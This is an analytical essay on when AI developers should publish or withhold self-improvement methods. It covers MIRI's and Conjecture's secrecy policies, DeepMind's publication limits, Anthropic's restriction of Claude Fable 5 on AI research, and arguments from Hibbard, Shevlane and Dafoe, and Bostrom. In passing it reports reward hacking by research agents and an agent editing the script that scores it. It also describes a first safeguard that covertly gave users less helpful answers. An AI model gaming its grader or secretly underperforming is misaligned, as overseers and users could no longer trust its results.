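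In practice, the researchers themselves seem to have had much of the say. Evan Hubinger, who joined MIRI after an internship at OpenAI, agreed with the institute that his research agenda was a reasonable exception, so his work stayed public by default. He studied inner alignment, the problem of making sure that a trained system pursues the goal its developers trained it on, and he thought this needed collaboration with other safety groups and machine learning researchers. He still meant to check each result for possible harm before publishing it.

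Someone who replied to his announcement described the rule as looser than its name suggests, saying that a research programme should be made public without much bureaucracy if everyone involved thought it obviously should be. The same person warned that machine learning rewards publication so strongly that many people would decide too quickly that their own work was safe. This is a weakness in leaving the decision to researchers, and an argument for a default of silence, which at least removes the pressure to decide early.

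MIRI was the first prominent group in the field to do this, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that the step was useful if only because it would generate data on its consequences. OpenAI had written in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its "traditional publishing in the future", and Clark said OpenAI was still in the early stages of acting on this.

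### Conjecture's levels of secrecy

Conjecture, an AI safety company led by Connor Leahy, wrote much more detailed rules. The company had roots in EleutherAI, an open collective that builds and releases language models, and its staff had found it difficult to handle dangerous information in a community that worked in public. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) reproduces the rules except for details of the company's computer security. Conjecture published the policy so that outsiders could hold the company to it, and so that other organisations could adopt similar rules and speak to Conjecture more freely.

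Conjecture's policy covers only information that could speed up progress toward artificial general intelligence, not information that might merely embarrass the company. Its five examples are code that trains networks faster, a new technique for doing so, a new theory that leads to such techniques, the fact that Conjecture has used a published technique to train networks faster, and the fact that it is interested in doing so. In the last two examples, the technique is already public, but secrecy avoids drawing attention to it. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an attention hazard.

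The main argument for dividing up information inside the company is arithmetical. If each person keeps every secret with probability $q$, and people leak independently of each other, then $n$ people all keep them with probability

$$q^n$$

The probability that 30 people all keep a secret is 74 percent if each is 99 percent reliable, 21 percent at 95 percent reliability, and only 4 percent at 90 percent. Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with the whole company would leak. The calculation is the same as for the unilateralist's curse, except that people leak instead of misjudging a danger. At 95 percent reliability, a project team of five would have a 77 percent chance of keeping all its secrets, so small groups help a great deal but don't make a leak unlikely.

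The policy divides repositories of code, projects and (where necessary) single ideas into three levels.

| Level | Who may know | How it moves to the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals on a written list, which always includes the company's "infohazard coordinator" | Every member of the project and the coordinator must agree to make it private |
| Private | Groups on a written list, such as Conjecture itself or another safety organisation | Every member of the project must agree to make it public, and so must a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
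| Public | Anyone | Conjecture assumes that it can never take the information back |

Leahy was the coordinator, and three colleagues were next in line for the role. Any employee could ask him to start a project as secret, and he had to accept unless he could show that the matter was too complicated to accept immediately. Any new technical project that might conceivably make AI more capable began as secret. People on secret projects could tell colleagues that they worked on such projects, but not how many or what they were about. Each project had an access document that named the people who knew about it and listed any facts they could share more widely. By default, they discussed everything else aloud and avoided writing it down when they could.

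A member who wanted to bring in someone new had to consult the project leader and then give everyone else a chance to object. The coordinator settled any disagreement and could veto even a unanimous choice. Conjecture did not ask its staff to lie about any of this. If asked directly, staff were supposed to say they were following a policy that hid some things, and to explain why.

Conjecture's employees and interns had to sign nondisclosure agreements that repeated the rules. Conjecture would dismiss anyone who broke the rules intentionally, including its senior leaders, but treated honest mistakes more leniently. The coordinator judged whether a breach was intentional, and if he was the suspect, the next person in line would judge him. No such penalty applied between organisations, where Conjecture relied mostly on the threat of a permanently ruined reputation. It thought this was enough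 while the field stayed small.

The policy explains how to handle secrets more precisely than how to recognise them. Apart from the five examples, project leaders and the coordinator decide what counts as hazardous. Conjecture designed the policy to prevent accidental leaks and left espionage to other policies.

Requiring everyone to agree before publication prevents one researcher who underestimates a danger from releasing a finding, but it also lets one who overestimates the danger block a harmless finding. If each of five members has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless finding, the chance that at least one of them blocks it is about 41 percent, before any outsider is consulted. Conjecture accepted this bias toward secrecy because it thought a leak could be catastrophic. The outside reviewers (it was considering Yudkowsky, Hubinger and two others) could correct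 a mistaken decision to publish but not a mistaken veto.

### Publication rules at the companies

Frontier developers control disclosure through employment contracts and internal review. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) says that generative AI papers the company considered "strategic" had to wait six months before publication, and that researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing.

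One current DeepMind researcher could not imagine the company now releasing "the transformer papers" for general use. The transformer is the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that OpenAI, a competitor, later used to build ChatGPT. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) describes the new rules as a way to keep a competitive advantage, part of a shift from open research toward products.

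These accounts all come from one newspaper report with anonymous sources, but a named researcher had described something similar a month earlier. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) explained why he was leaving DeepMind after seven years of work on machine learning security. He wrote that getting papers approved had become much harder, and that he had published only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say". He blamed the company's leadership for not sharing his belief that research on security flaws should be open by default. He kept the details of his complaints private.

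Carlini moved to Anthropic, where he expected a different publication policy. As he understood it, the company does not publish how it trains its models or designs its products, but does publish its safety research, because safety should not be a competitive advantage. He based this on more than twenty hours of conversations before he joined, and admitted that he had received assurances that other people might not get.

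Review of papers does nothing about what people remember when they leave. DeepMind has used noncompete clauses that keep some departing staff out of the industry for up to a year, as TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports. A clause like this delays the spread of a method without anyone having to identify it. (Agreements that stop staff from criticising a company are a separate matter and bear more on accountability.)

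OpenAI omitted GPT-4's size, architecture, training data, training compute and training method from the model's technical report in March 2023, citing both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. It did not say which details were dangerous to publish and which were only commercially valuable. Anthropic gave the same two reasons in 2026 when it cut material from METR's report.

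### Anthropic's limits on outside AI research

In June 2026 Anthropic applied similar reasoning to the use of a model. Jeremy Howard, head of the nonprofit research group Fast AI, alleged that the company let itself use its top model for frontier AI research while promising to sabotage anyone else who tried. Anthropic's documents confirm most of his allegation.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. According to its *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its safety tests, Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a version for a small number of vetted partners, but has more safeguards. Most of these deal with cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, but one set of classifiers (programs that sort requests by subject) targets work that would accelerate frontier AI development, such as building the systems for a model's first and largest stage of training,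 spreading training across many machines, or designing specialised chips.

Under the first version of this safeguard, Fable 5 would answer such requests less helpfully, and the user would not be told. The safeguard would work partly by modifying the query and steering the model, as *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations, according to the original wording, which the software developer Willison (2026) preserved on his website.

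AI researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that even safety experts who usually side with Anthropic were critical. The company apologised on 10 June, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and its system card records the change the next day. From then on, app users who triggered the safeguard got an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and a notice of the switch. When requests from other companies' software triggered it, Anthropic blocked them by default and gave a reason. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* points out that Anthropic had made the restriction visible but had not removed it.

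The other half of Howard's allegation is also accurate. Anthropic's system card describes extensive internal use of Mythos 5 before its release, including an investigation into a new way of steering models. "Sabotage" fairly describes the first version of the safeguard, which lasted about two days, but poorly describes the visible version. Both versions restricted what outsiders could do with a model, but neither concealed a method that Anthropic would otherwise have published.

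Anthropic gave safety as its main reason. It worried about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. It added that its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* explains that the company might want more than a written prohibition because AI researchers use Claude so widely that violations would be hard to trace to a particular competitor, and because the terms bind only those who care about complying. These are good reasons to use classifiers, but they apply equally well if the terms exist to protect Anthropic's business.

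The same document somewhat weakens the safety reason for secrecy, because Anthropic itself assessed the danger from Mythos 5 as limited. It judged that the model was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, and it saw no sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. This assessment is still compatible with the safety reason, since a model can speed up a competitor without replacing anybody.

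Critics suspected a commercial motive. Goldman reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the episode strengthened the argument that AI safety has been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Others accused Anthropic of gatekeeping to harm potential competitors, according to Mint's *Anthropic's new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions*. The company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the release, so it had an obvious interest in protecting its lead. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says the motives may have been mixed and considers the restriction legitimate under either one.

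### Which motive explains withholding

Researchers in the field had been predicting something like this. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of them, conducted in August and September 2025 and lasting 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier developers, four had done so before, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. The interviewers asked, among other things, whether companies would publicly release models that could meaningfully accelerate AI research.

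Of the 20 participants who answered this clearly, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected companies to release them, and six gave more complicated answers. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for participants who expected companies or governments increasingly to reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. That prediction is broader, since a company can reserve more of its systems without keeping all of them internal. One possibility raised in the interviews was that companies would sell weaker versions of their models and keep the full capabilities for themselves. Anthropic did roughly this nine months later, though only for certain subjects.

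The interviewers grouped the reasons that participants gave for internal use, and one transcript could contain several.

| Reason for keeping research-capable models internal | Transcripts | Does it also apply to publishing a method? |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive advantage: a released model could speed up rivals | 12 | Yes |
| Limited compute: serving the public uses computing power that the company could spend on its own research | 10 | No, since publishing a paper takes almost none |
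| Security and diffusion: others might misuse, copy or reverse-engineer the model | 6 | Yes |

Competitive advantage came up twice as often as security. Besides fear of harm, Field and colleagues' security category includes distrust of other people's intentions and the commercial concern that a released model will lose value because competitors can train their own models on its answers.

The study cannot show what motivates the companies, because participants were explaining what they expected companies to do, and most of them did not work at one. The team invited 182 people and only 25 took part, 10 of whom came through personal contacts or recommendations. Krueger, who co-wrote the study, has also called open research on self-improvement unconscionable. Still, the participants best placed to know how frontier developers think mostly gave commercial explanations.

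Commercial interest also favors secrecy more clearly for methods than for models. Financial pressure came up in ten transcripts as a reason to release a model, and a start-up founder argued that holding one back is expensive for companies that have to raise another 20 billion dollars every year. A company earns money by letting customers use its models but earns nothing directly from publishing its training procedure, so this pressure doesn't apply to methods.

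Fear of harm and commercial interest both give a company reason to keep a powerful self-improvement method secret, so withholding it is not evidence of either motive. Cases where the two motives would lead a company to act differently are more useful to examine.

DeepMind reportedly held back research that showed Google's models performing poorly, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Fear of harm might explain a delay in publishing an unfixed security flaw, but it doesn't explain hiding a disappointing test result, which is embarrassing but not dangerous. MIRI, by contrast, had no product to protect, and it expected secrecy to make it harder to attract donors and new researchers. Commercial interest is therefore a poor explanation for MIRI's secrecy rule, though fear of harm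 is not the whole explanation either, since MIRI also wanted to work without interruption.

DeepMind's embargo looks commercial because it lasts a fixed six months. That is a useful head start for a product, but a dangerous method does not become safe after six months. A developer worried about harm would be more likely to tie publication to a change in the risk, such as a working defence, or to the agreement of people outside the company, as Conjecture did.

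Who can still get the information is also evidence of why a developer withholds it. Somebody who fears harm has reason to share a method with a careful competitor, and both MIRI and Conjecture allowed sharing with other safety groups. A company protecting its market would exclude its strongest competitors first, however careful they were. Anthropic's classifiers sorted requests by subject, regardless of the requester's safeguards. This may have been because checking every customer is difficult. But the company was already giving vetted outsiders access to Mythos 5 for cybersecurity and planned to do the same for biology. A similar arrangement for AI developers with strong safeguards would be evidence that its stated reason was sincere.

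The most demanding test is whether a developer restricts itself. In the thread that Willison quotes, Howard argued that a company that has the best model and wants to slow down self-improvement should stop using that model for frontier research. Anthropic could reply, without contradicting itself, that it trusts its own safeguards more than other people's. But every developer can believe this about itself, and acting on that belief requires no sacrifice. A company that accepted the same limit on its own researchers would give up part of its lead, which a company interested only in staying ahead would have no reason to do.

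## The case for publishing methods

*Open Source AI* (2008) made an early case for openness, starting from the fear that a small group will use AI for its own ends. Its author, Bill Hibbard, worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and had written open-source software for displaying data in three dimensions. He observed that writers usually describe the danger as AI against humanity, and added that it is also important to stop a few people from using AI to become dictators over everyone else. Even without a dictator, machines that did every job better than people would make their owners very rich and leave most others with no way to earn a living.

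### Designers as agents for humanity

Hibbard uses "agent" to mean somebody who makes decisions on behalf of others, as elected officials do for citizens and managers do for a company's owners. Agents can become corrupt and serve their own interests. Transparency protects against this by letting the people they represent see their decisions and circumstances. Hibbard argues that the designers of superhuman AI, and those who control the resources for it, are agents for all of humanity whether they like it or not, because what they build will affect everyone. The law doesn't treat them this way, so they may feel no duty to humanity, and even those who do will face intense temptation. He wanted law and public opinion to recognise them as humanity's agents, and he wanted the design of the AI to be open source.

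This argument supports some kinds of disclosure better than others. Shareholders can check on managers through audited accounts without seeing the company's manufacturing recipes. The public could likewise learn a lot about a developer from what its systems do internally and who can give them orders. Hibbard doesn't explain why transparency has to extend to the design. One good reason is that an AI's design determines whose instructions it follows, and a design that secretly favored its owners would not show up in any accounts.

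Hibbard also argues that many readers will find mistakes that a closed team misses. Yudkowsky had proposed designing an AI together with a proof that it would stay friendly to people however much it changed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, answered with a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he only wanted to prove that the AI would keep its friendly intentions. Hibbard sides with Legg. He argues that a guarantee about the AI's intentions is also a guarantee about the physical world, because a physical machine has to carry them out. Without such a guarantee, he thinks the next best protection is for as many intelligent people as possible to search the design for flaws.

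Hibbard may reach this conclusion too quickly, since an engineer could still prove that a program keeps its goals as long as the hardware works as specified. But his argument for having many readers doesn't depend on this. Proposed mathematical proofs often contain errors, and he thinks open publication is the best way to find them. Readers also need the design itself to check that it meets the conditions of the proof, because even a flawless proof may not apply if the developer runs a slightly different program.

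*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls for "extreme transparency" because errors can go unnoticed in private work. Alignment researchers would register their plans in advance and release their data, testing code and intermediate versions of their models from the outset. The paper cites safety standards for industrial systems and aircraft software, which require fully reviewable evidence. But aircraft manufacturers show that evidence to certification authorities and don't have to publish their code, so the precedent supports inspection by qualified outsiders more than publication.

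Hibbard also valued openness because he thought the law would have to change. He expected a strenuous political debate, and thought open designs would set a cooperative tone by reassuring people that they, and experts they trusted, had a part in the decision. The Singularity Institute's position puzzled him because its long-time leader, Yudkowsky, had expressed contempt for politics but also insisted that AI must meet strict constraints. Hibbard couldn't see who would enforce them except governments. He asked whether the institute meant to build a friendly AI that would take control of the world before governments or richer competitors could react. He acknowledged that its leadership was becoming more diffuse. Ben Goertzel had become director of research in early 2007, and the institute was now sponsoring an open-source AI project.

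Hibbard's evidence that openness encourages cooperation comes from his own experience with software. None of the fears he had before releasing his first system in 1989 came true, and its users' generosity constantly surprised him, while the community around a proprietary system in his department suffered from mistrust. He calls this evidence anecdotal, and the software he released had very little to offer a malicious user.

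### A race between careful and careless groups

Hibbard conceded that open-source AI might enable malicious or incompetent people to build harmful systems. He argued that competent, well-meaning people should outcompete them, and that the resulting AIs should stop the harmful ones. He expected the well-meaning side to be ahead because liberal democracies lead in science and technology, and their governments control far more technological resources than any other institution. In his view, a broad public movement would keep those governments working for everyone, with advice from bodies such as the US National Academies.

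He accepts that humanity has arguably benefited from secrecy about nuclear and biological weapons, but thinks they are a bad analogy for AI. Those weapons can only kill and harm people. The elites who control them have reason not to use them, since they would destroy productive capacity and lose their legitimacy. An elite that used AI selfishly would lose no productive capacity and would gain power. It could also use AI to stop anyone else from developing AI, which is much harder to do with the weapons. These differences make an AI secret more dangerous in the wrong hands, but they don't make publication safe, because a reckless reader who developed AI first could shut out competitors just as easily.

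Hibbard's reply to the danger depends on gradual progress, and he defends that assumption. He expected people to spend years with talking computers and household robots before human-level AI arrived, and he expected that experience to start a serious political debate. Even after that, he thought years or decades might pass before any explosive increase in intelligence, because a brain needs time to learn from the world.

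A simple model shows why the pace matters so much. Suppose a careful group has $r$ times the resources of the fastest reckless reader, and both get a published method on the same day. The careful group spends $s$ months on safety, then needs $t$ months to reach some dangerous level of capability. If that time shrinks in proportion to resources, the reckless reader needs $rt$ months, and the careful group finishes first only if

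$$(r-1)\,t > s$$

If safety work takes three years and the method takes the careful group one year, the group needs more than four times the resources of a reader who skips the safety work to finish first. If the method takes two months, the group needs more than 19 times as much. Greater resources therefore help more when progress is slow.

It also matters who the richer group is. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski (2026), a co-founder of the software company Databricks, describes an industry in which a few private companies increasingly have the most capable models, the largest computing clusters and many of the best researchers. If he is right, the front-runner in Hibbard's race would probably be a company rather than a democratic government, and Hibbard's own argument about agents gives the public reason not to assume that the company's intentions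 are good.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) links an intelligence explosion particularly to systems that can improve a wide range of their own capabilities fully autonomously. Such an explosion would leave readers much less time to find errors and legislators much less time to act. Secrecy would not be safe either, since a corrupt group with a private method could take control before outsiders knew the method existed. Fast progress would make a wrong choice between publishing and secrecy more harmful, and Hibbard gives little help in choosing because he expects progress to be slow. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the self-improvement loop was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026. If they are correct, Hibbard has been right so far about the pace.

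### Openness and the balance of power

Hibbard's worry about private advantage came up again in June 2026, in the dispute over Claude Fable 5. In the thread that Willison quotes, Howard demanded that the leading company keep its best model out of frontier research and that everyone else have access to it. By definition, he wrote, the frontier would then stop advancing, and the world would avoid a dangerous imbalance of power. Anthropic had chosen the opposite, so he expected the imbalance to grow.

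Howard's rule would not stop frontier progress for long. Other companies could use the leader's model to build a better one, and the restriction would then apply to whichever company was ahead. But the rule would reliably narrow the gap between the leader and everyone else, so it would do more to reduce unequal power than to slow progress. Howard doesn't want a slowdown anyway. He would prefer to open self-improvement up and "democratize it as much as possible". In his thread, he gives little reason for this preference beyond the danger of the imbalance, and he doesn't address careless users.

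A November 2026 Anthropic video for investors, which Willison (2026) transcribed, illustrates how secret methods add to a company's power. In it, co-founder Tom Brown explains what the company calls compute multipliers. A fourfold multiplier is a discovery that lets the company train a given model with 25 units of computing power instead of 100. Multipliers compound, so three fourfold ones would make the same hardware 64 times as effective. Brown calls this advantage "hard to replicate" and expects Claude eventually to find multipliers entirely by itself. He was addressing potential shareholders, so he had reason to make the advantage sound durable.

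If a company has ten times the hardware of its nearest rival and three secret methods that each make its hardware four times as productive, its effective advantage is 640 to one. Publishing the methods would reduce this to ten to one, but the hardware gap would remain. In practice, those who already have a lot of hardware gain most from publication, so it may spread power from the largest company to the next few without spreading it much further.

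Konwinski acknowledges this limit. He rejects "openness at all costs" and proposes a research commons with its own staff and computing power, funded by public and philanthropic money, though he admits that its budget would not match those of the largest companies. He objects to Anthropic's restriction because the company assumed the decision was its to make. He compares AI to the internet, where telecom and computing incumbents had every incentive to build a closed system but a few people kept the basic protocols open. The comparison supports his case about innovation more than his case about safety. Communication protocols become more useful as more people adopt them, and nobody feared that one careless adopter could cause a catastrophe.

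In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, predicts that a single private company will never keep control of such a powerful technology. He expects that either the government will take control of it or it will be open, and he considers an open ecosystem far safer. In an earlier audio essay, Lambert described two or perhaps three companies consolidating into an oligopoly with the best models and the resources to build the next ones. Like Hibbard, he doubts the scenario that would make openness most dangerous, writing that recursive self-improvement "isn't quite the right mental model" of progress from here.

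### Why researchers publish self-improving systems

Researchers who build self-improving systems tend to give plainer reasons for publishing, when they give any. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) released its complete source code so that others could reproduce the system, build on it and extend it to more models and settings. Some companies treat openness as a principle. Base Labs' *A note from the lab* promises to "publish without exception", on the grounds that much of the science of training is kept inside frontier developers. Reflection AI's *frontier open intelligence* argues that publishing results lets others question and build on them, and points out that today's AI companies grew out of openly shared ideas. Both companies compete for attention with larger, closed ones, so openness is in their commercial interest, just as secrecy is in Anthropic's.

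In September 2026 the company Weco AI published an algorithm for improving an AI research agent. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent gets a fixed budget to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's own code. A rewrite replaces the current version only if it has a higher average score on data the inner agent never sees. Over eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

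The team also tested whether better research agents are better at improving research agents. They compared an agent from partway through the run with the human-built agent, putting each in charge of the outer loop. Over three runs each, the average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782. Srikanth and colleagues call this inconclusive. Their system improves itself, but they have not shown that the improvement accelerates.

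They present self-improvement as a way to offset the rising cost of research as problems get harder. They discuss noisy measurements, cost and the difficulty of understanding the resulting agents, but not whether publishing the method is risky.

Their paper is, however, a good example of what other readers can do with a published method. The final agent has a new rule meant to stop it from choosing solutions that scored well by luck, but when the team replayed old runs, they found that the rule had never changed a choice. An outsider told only that the rule existed would have overestimated its effect. The agent also patched a scoring script that crashed on every test case whenever one failed. Srikanth and colleagues describe this as the agent repairing a fault it could have exploited. Another safety researcher might be more troubled by an agent that edits the code that grades it, and can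 raise that concern because the team reported the episode.

Publication has opened the whole area to this kind of examination. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) reviews the evaluation evidence behind claims of recursive self-improvement, citing work that ranges from coding agents to trading research and urban navigation. Large companies publish methods too. In *Recursa*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a system from Alibaba that attempts tasks in a new field, diagnoses its failures and edits its own written instructions. It keeps only the edits that fix failures without causing new ones. On a benchmark of legal work, the share of unseen tasks on which it passed every check rose from 30 to 55 percent with one model and from 35 to 46 percent with another. The system had no help from a stronger model, so a reader could use the method without access to a frontier developer's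 best model.

### When publication helps defenders

Knowledge that helps some people cause harm can help others prevent it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe ask which effect is larger. They wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first withheld partly for fear of misuse. Critics of that decision borrowed an argument from computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after warning the manufacturer. They said that attackers would get the knowledge anyway and that defenders needed it to prepare.

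Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication helps attackers less if they would have found the knowledge themselves, or if they lack the skill and resources to apply it. It most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Publishing a new insight mainly helps strong groups that could not quite have reached it alone, while publishing code helps weaker groups, and publishing model weights helps people who can't afford to train a model.

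On the other side, publication helps defenders if they can apply the knowledge and would not otherwise have had it, and if it brings more people to work on a solution. An effective solution must also exist and reach the people who need it at a reasonable cost. Shevlane and Dafoe's two clearest examples are at opposite extremes, and a self-improvement method has something in common with each.

| Question | Software flaw | Uranium enrichment in the 1960s | Self-improvement method |
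|---|---|---|---|
| Would dangerous users find it anyway? | Often | Few could | Strong developers might; most readers would not |
| Does the knowledge help defenders? | Yes, it shows them what to fix | Hardly; a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build a bunker | Yes, for studying the method and for improving defensive systems |
| Is there an effective defence? | Usually a complete fix, often within weeks | No adequate one | Safeguards for weak systems; no proven one for a much more capable system |
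| How does the defence spread? | Often by automatic update | Slowly and at great cost | Only to developers who choose to adopt it |

The paper's main analysis covers deliberate misuse, but an appendix extends it to carelessness. It gives the example of a graduate student who releases a computer worm he believes is harmless, which then spreads much more aggressively than he intended. The worry about self-improvement is mostly about carelessness. The reader who causes harm may be someone who wants a better product and skips the safety work.

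Companies and governments with plenty of hardware but few expert researchers are the readers most likely to fall in the Goldilocks zone. Srikanth and colleagues say their loop shifts part of the bottleneck from expert engineering to compute, which would bring more of these groups into the zone. Individuals may have the skill but lack the compute, though a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost only about $22,000.

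The most direct defence against an unsafe method is to fix it. Publication can help, because readers who copy a method may copy its safeguards too. In Weco's loop, the agent under test cannot see the scores that decide which agent survives. The team also measured reward hacking, in which an agent raises its measured score without achieving the intended improvement. Agents sped up small programs in isolation, and the researchers then checked whether the programs were still faster inside real training code. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55 percent for the starting agent to 32 percent for the final one, compared with 39 percent for the human-built agent. With only 38 cases, the difference between the final agent and the human-built one was about three cases, and the team could not identify which changes were responsible. Still, findings like this make other people's systems safer if they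 know about them.

A safeguard in a published algorithm spreads much less reliably than a software patch. A manufacturer can install a patch on millions of machines, but a published self-improvement method has no manufacturer to do this, and a reader in a hurry can delete the safeguard. A careless reader can also start a run that takes a week or two as soon as the paper appears, while a safety researcher has to study the method, find the fault, devise a remedy and persuade others to adopt it. This delay does little harm if the method is weak, but a method that leads to very fast progress might become dangerous before the remedy is in place.

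If a reader does build a dangerous system, the remaining defence is the one Hibbard proposed, stronger AI in better hands. A self-improvement method is more useful for this defence than a centrifuge blueprint, because defenders can apply it to their own systems, for example to find and repair software flaws before an attacker finds them. This works only while defenders have a large enough advantage in resources or time. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) accepts that restricting access concentrates power and that broad access may speed up countermeasures, but warns that for certain risks, such as biological ones, the benefits of openness may still not outweigh the harms.

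Shevlane and Dafoe reach a similar view of AI research in general. They tentatively conclude that publication will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and will do so more often than in computer security. People who misuse AI often exploit social habits that are hard to change, as when criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis leaves out other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and public control of science, so a harmful effect on security would not by itself settle whether to publish.

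They also reject the common excuse that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. A researcher should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" and should judge a line of research by what may grow out of it, since later work can remove the weaknesses that make a first version harmless. Today's published methods pass the first test fairly easily, because their gains are modest and outsiders have already learned from them. They do less well on the second, because self-improvement methods are meant to produce stronger successors. If the field publishes each advance on the grounds that it is small, it will have no obvious point at which to stop.

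## The case for disclosing selectively

A developer has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. It can report a result without explaining the method, show the method to a few outsiders, or publish everything a year later. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which should be closed. Selective disclosure makes sense if some parts of the work mainly help make AI safe and others mainly help make it more powerful.

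### Bostrom's analysis of openness

Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), treats openness as several separate choices, each a matter of degree. A project can be open about its science and source code, its data, its safety techniques, its capabilities, or its goals and governance. Even the most open companies of the time could have been more open, for example by putting webcams in the laboratory and letting outsiders listen to management meetings.

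Bostrom thinks almost any increase in openness is desirable in the short run. Free code and ideas let more people use existing techniques, though the effect is small because so much is already public. Over a longer period, companies might invest less in research if they couldn't profit from exclusive ideas. But openness also reduces duplicated work and attracts researchers who want to build a reputation. His best guess is that a developer who voluntarily publishes more basic research speeds up progress, and that this does more good than harm for some time.

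He judges the long-run effects of openness less favourably, because sharing science and code would leave competitors closer together when somebody is about to build extremely advanced AI. A developer with a month's lead could not stop for six months of safety work without letting a less careful competitor overtake it. A close race also discourages safeguards that reduce performance. If a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead can use it without falling behind.

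However, openness makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI for itself. The balance depends partly on whose interests count. Almost 1 percent of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a strong reason to want faster progress. But a person who gives future generations equal weight should worry more about anything that raises the risk of a permanent catastrophe.

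Bostrom calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Developers get plenty of objective feedback about what their systems can do, but they can more easily fool themselves about whether those systems are safe, so outside criticism is especially useful on safety. Outsiders may also devote a larger share of their effort to safety than the developer would, since everyone benefits from it, while the developer has stronger selfish reasons to work on performance.

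Nick Bostrom generally welcomes openness about developers' goals and governance, because a competitor who expects to share in the benefits has less reason to cut corners on safety. He is less sure about openness on capabilities. It helps governments and the public prepare, and accurate forecasts could bring more money into safety research when it is needed. However, in a simple model he developed with two colleagues, developers who know more about each other's progress take more risks, even if they learn nothing that helps them build AI.

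### Dividing a disclosure

Developers can disclose selectively by publishing results and failures but not the method. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from biology. Scientists who discovered a new strain of a highly lethal nerve toxin left its genetic sequence out of their first publication but shared the sequence with colleagues who could help develop an antitoxin.

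The protection depends on how hard it is for a reader to supply the missing part. Bostrom offers a model that shows this, though he calls it too simple to be realistic. Building an AI takes $k$ key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of $r$ per year. The chance that $n$ researchers working together for $y$ years find all of them is

$$\left(1-e^{-rny}\right)^k$$

With three ideas and $ry$ set to 0.1, a lone researcher has about a 1 in 1,160 chance of finding all three, and a team of ten has a 25 percent chance. If someone publishes two of the ideas, the lone researcher's chance rises to about 1 in 10 and the team's to 63 percent. Partial publication therefore helps the weaker group proportionally much more, and the developer has to be confident that the idea it withheld is hard to find.

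A developer can also disclose its methods to some people and not others. MIRI's 2018 policy allowed this, though Nate Soares conceded that the policy would make it harder to collaborate with outside researchers on MIRI's newer work. Computer security teams have a more formal system, the Traffic Light Protocol, which labels information white (share with anyone), green (share with closely trusted people), amber (share only with those who need to know) or red (share with nobody else).

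Every additional recipient also makes a leak more likely, as Conjecture's policy recognised. Wasil and colleagues consider 100 people who are each 99.5 percent reliable, which gives about a 39 percent chance of a leak. (The paper gives 60 percent, which is roughly the chance that the secret holds.)

Researchers can also delay disclosure. Under what Wasil and colleagues call responsive release, they write up a hazardous finding, put a verifiable date on the paper and store it in an encrypted repository. They publish when another team publishes something similar enough, and may choose to publish after a set period if nobody does. The date protects their claim to the discovery, much as Robert Hooke protected his by publishing his law of springs as an anagram. But somebody has to decide what counts as similar, and if the stored method is much better than the published one, releasing it could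 still do harm.

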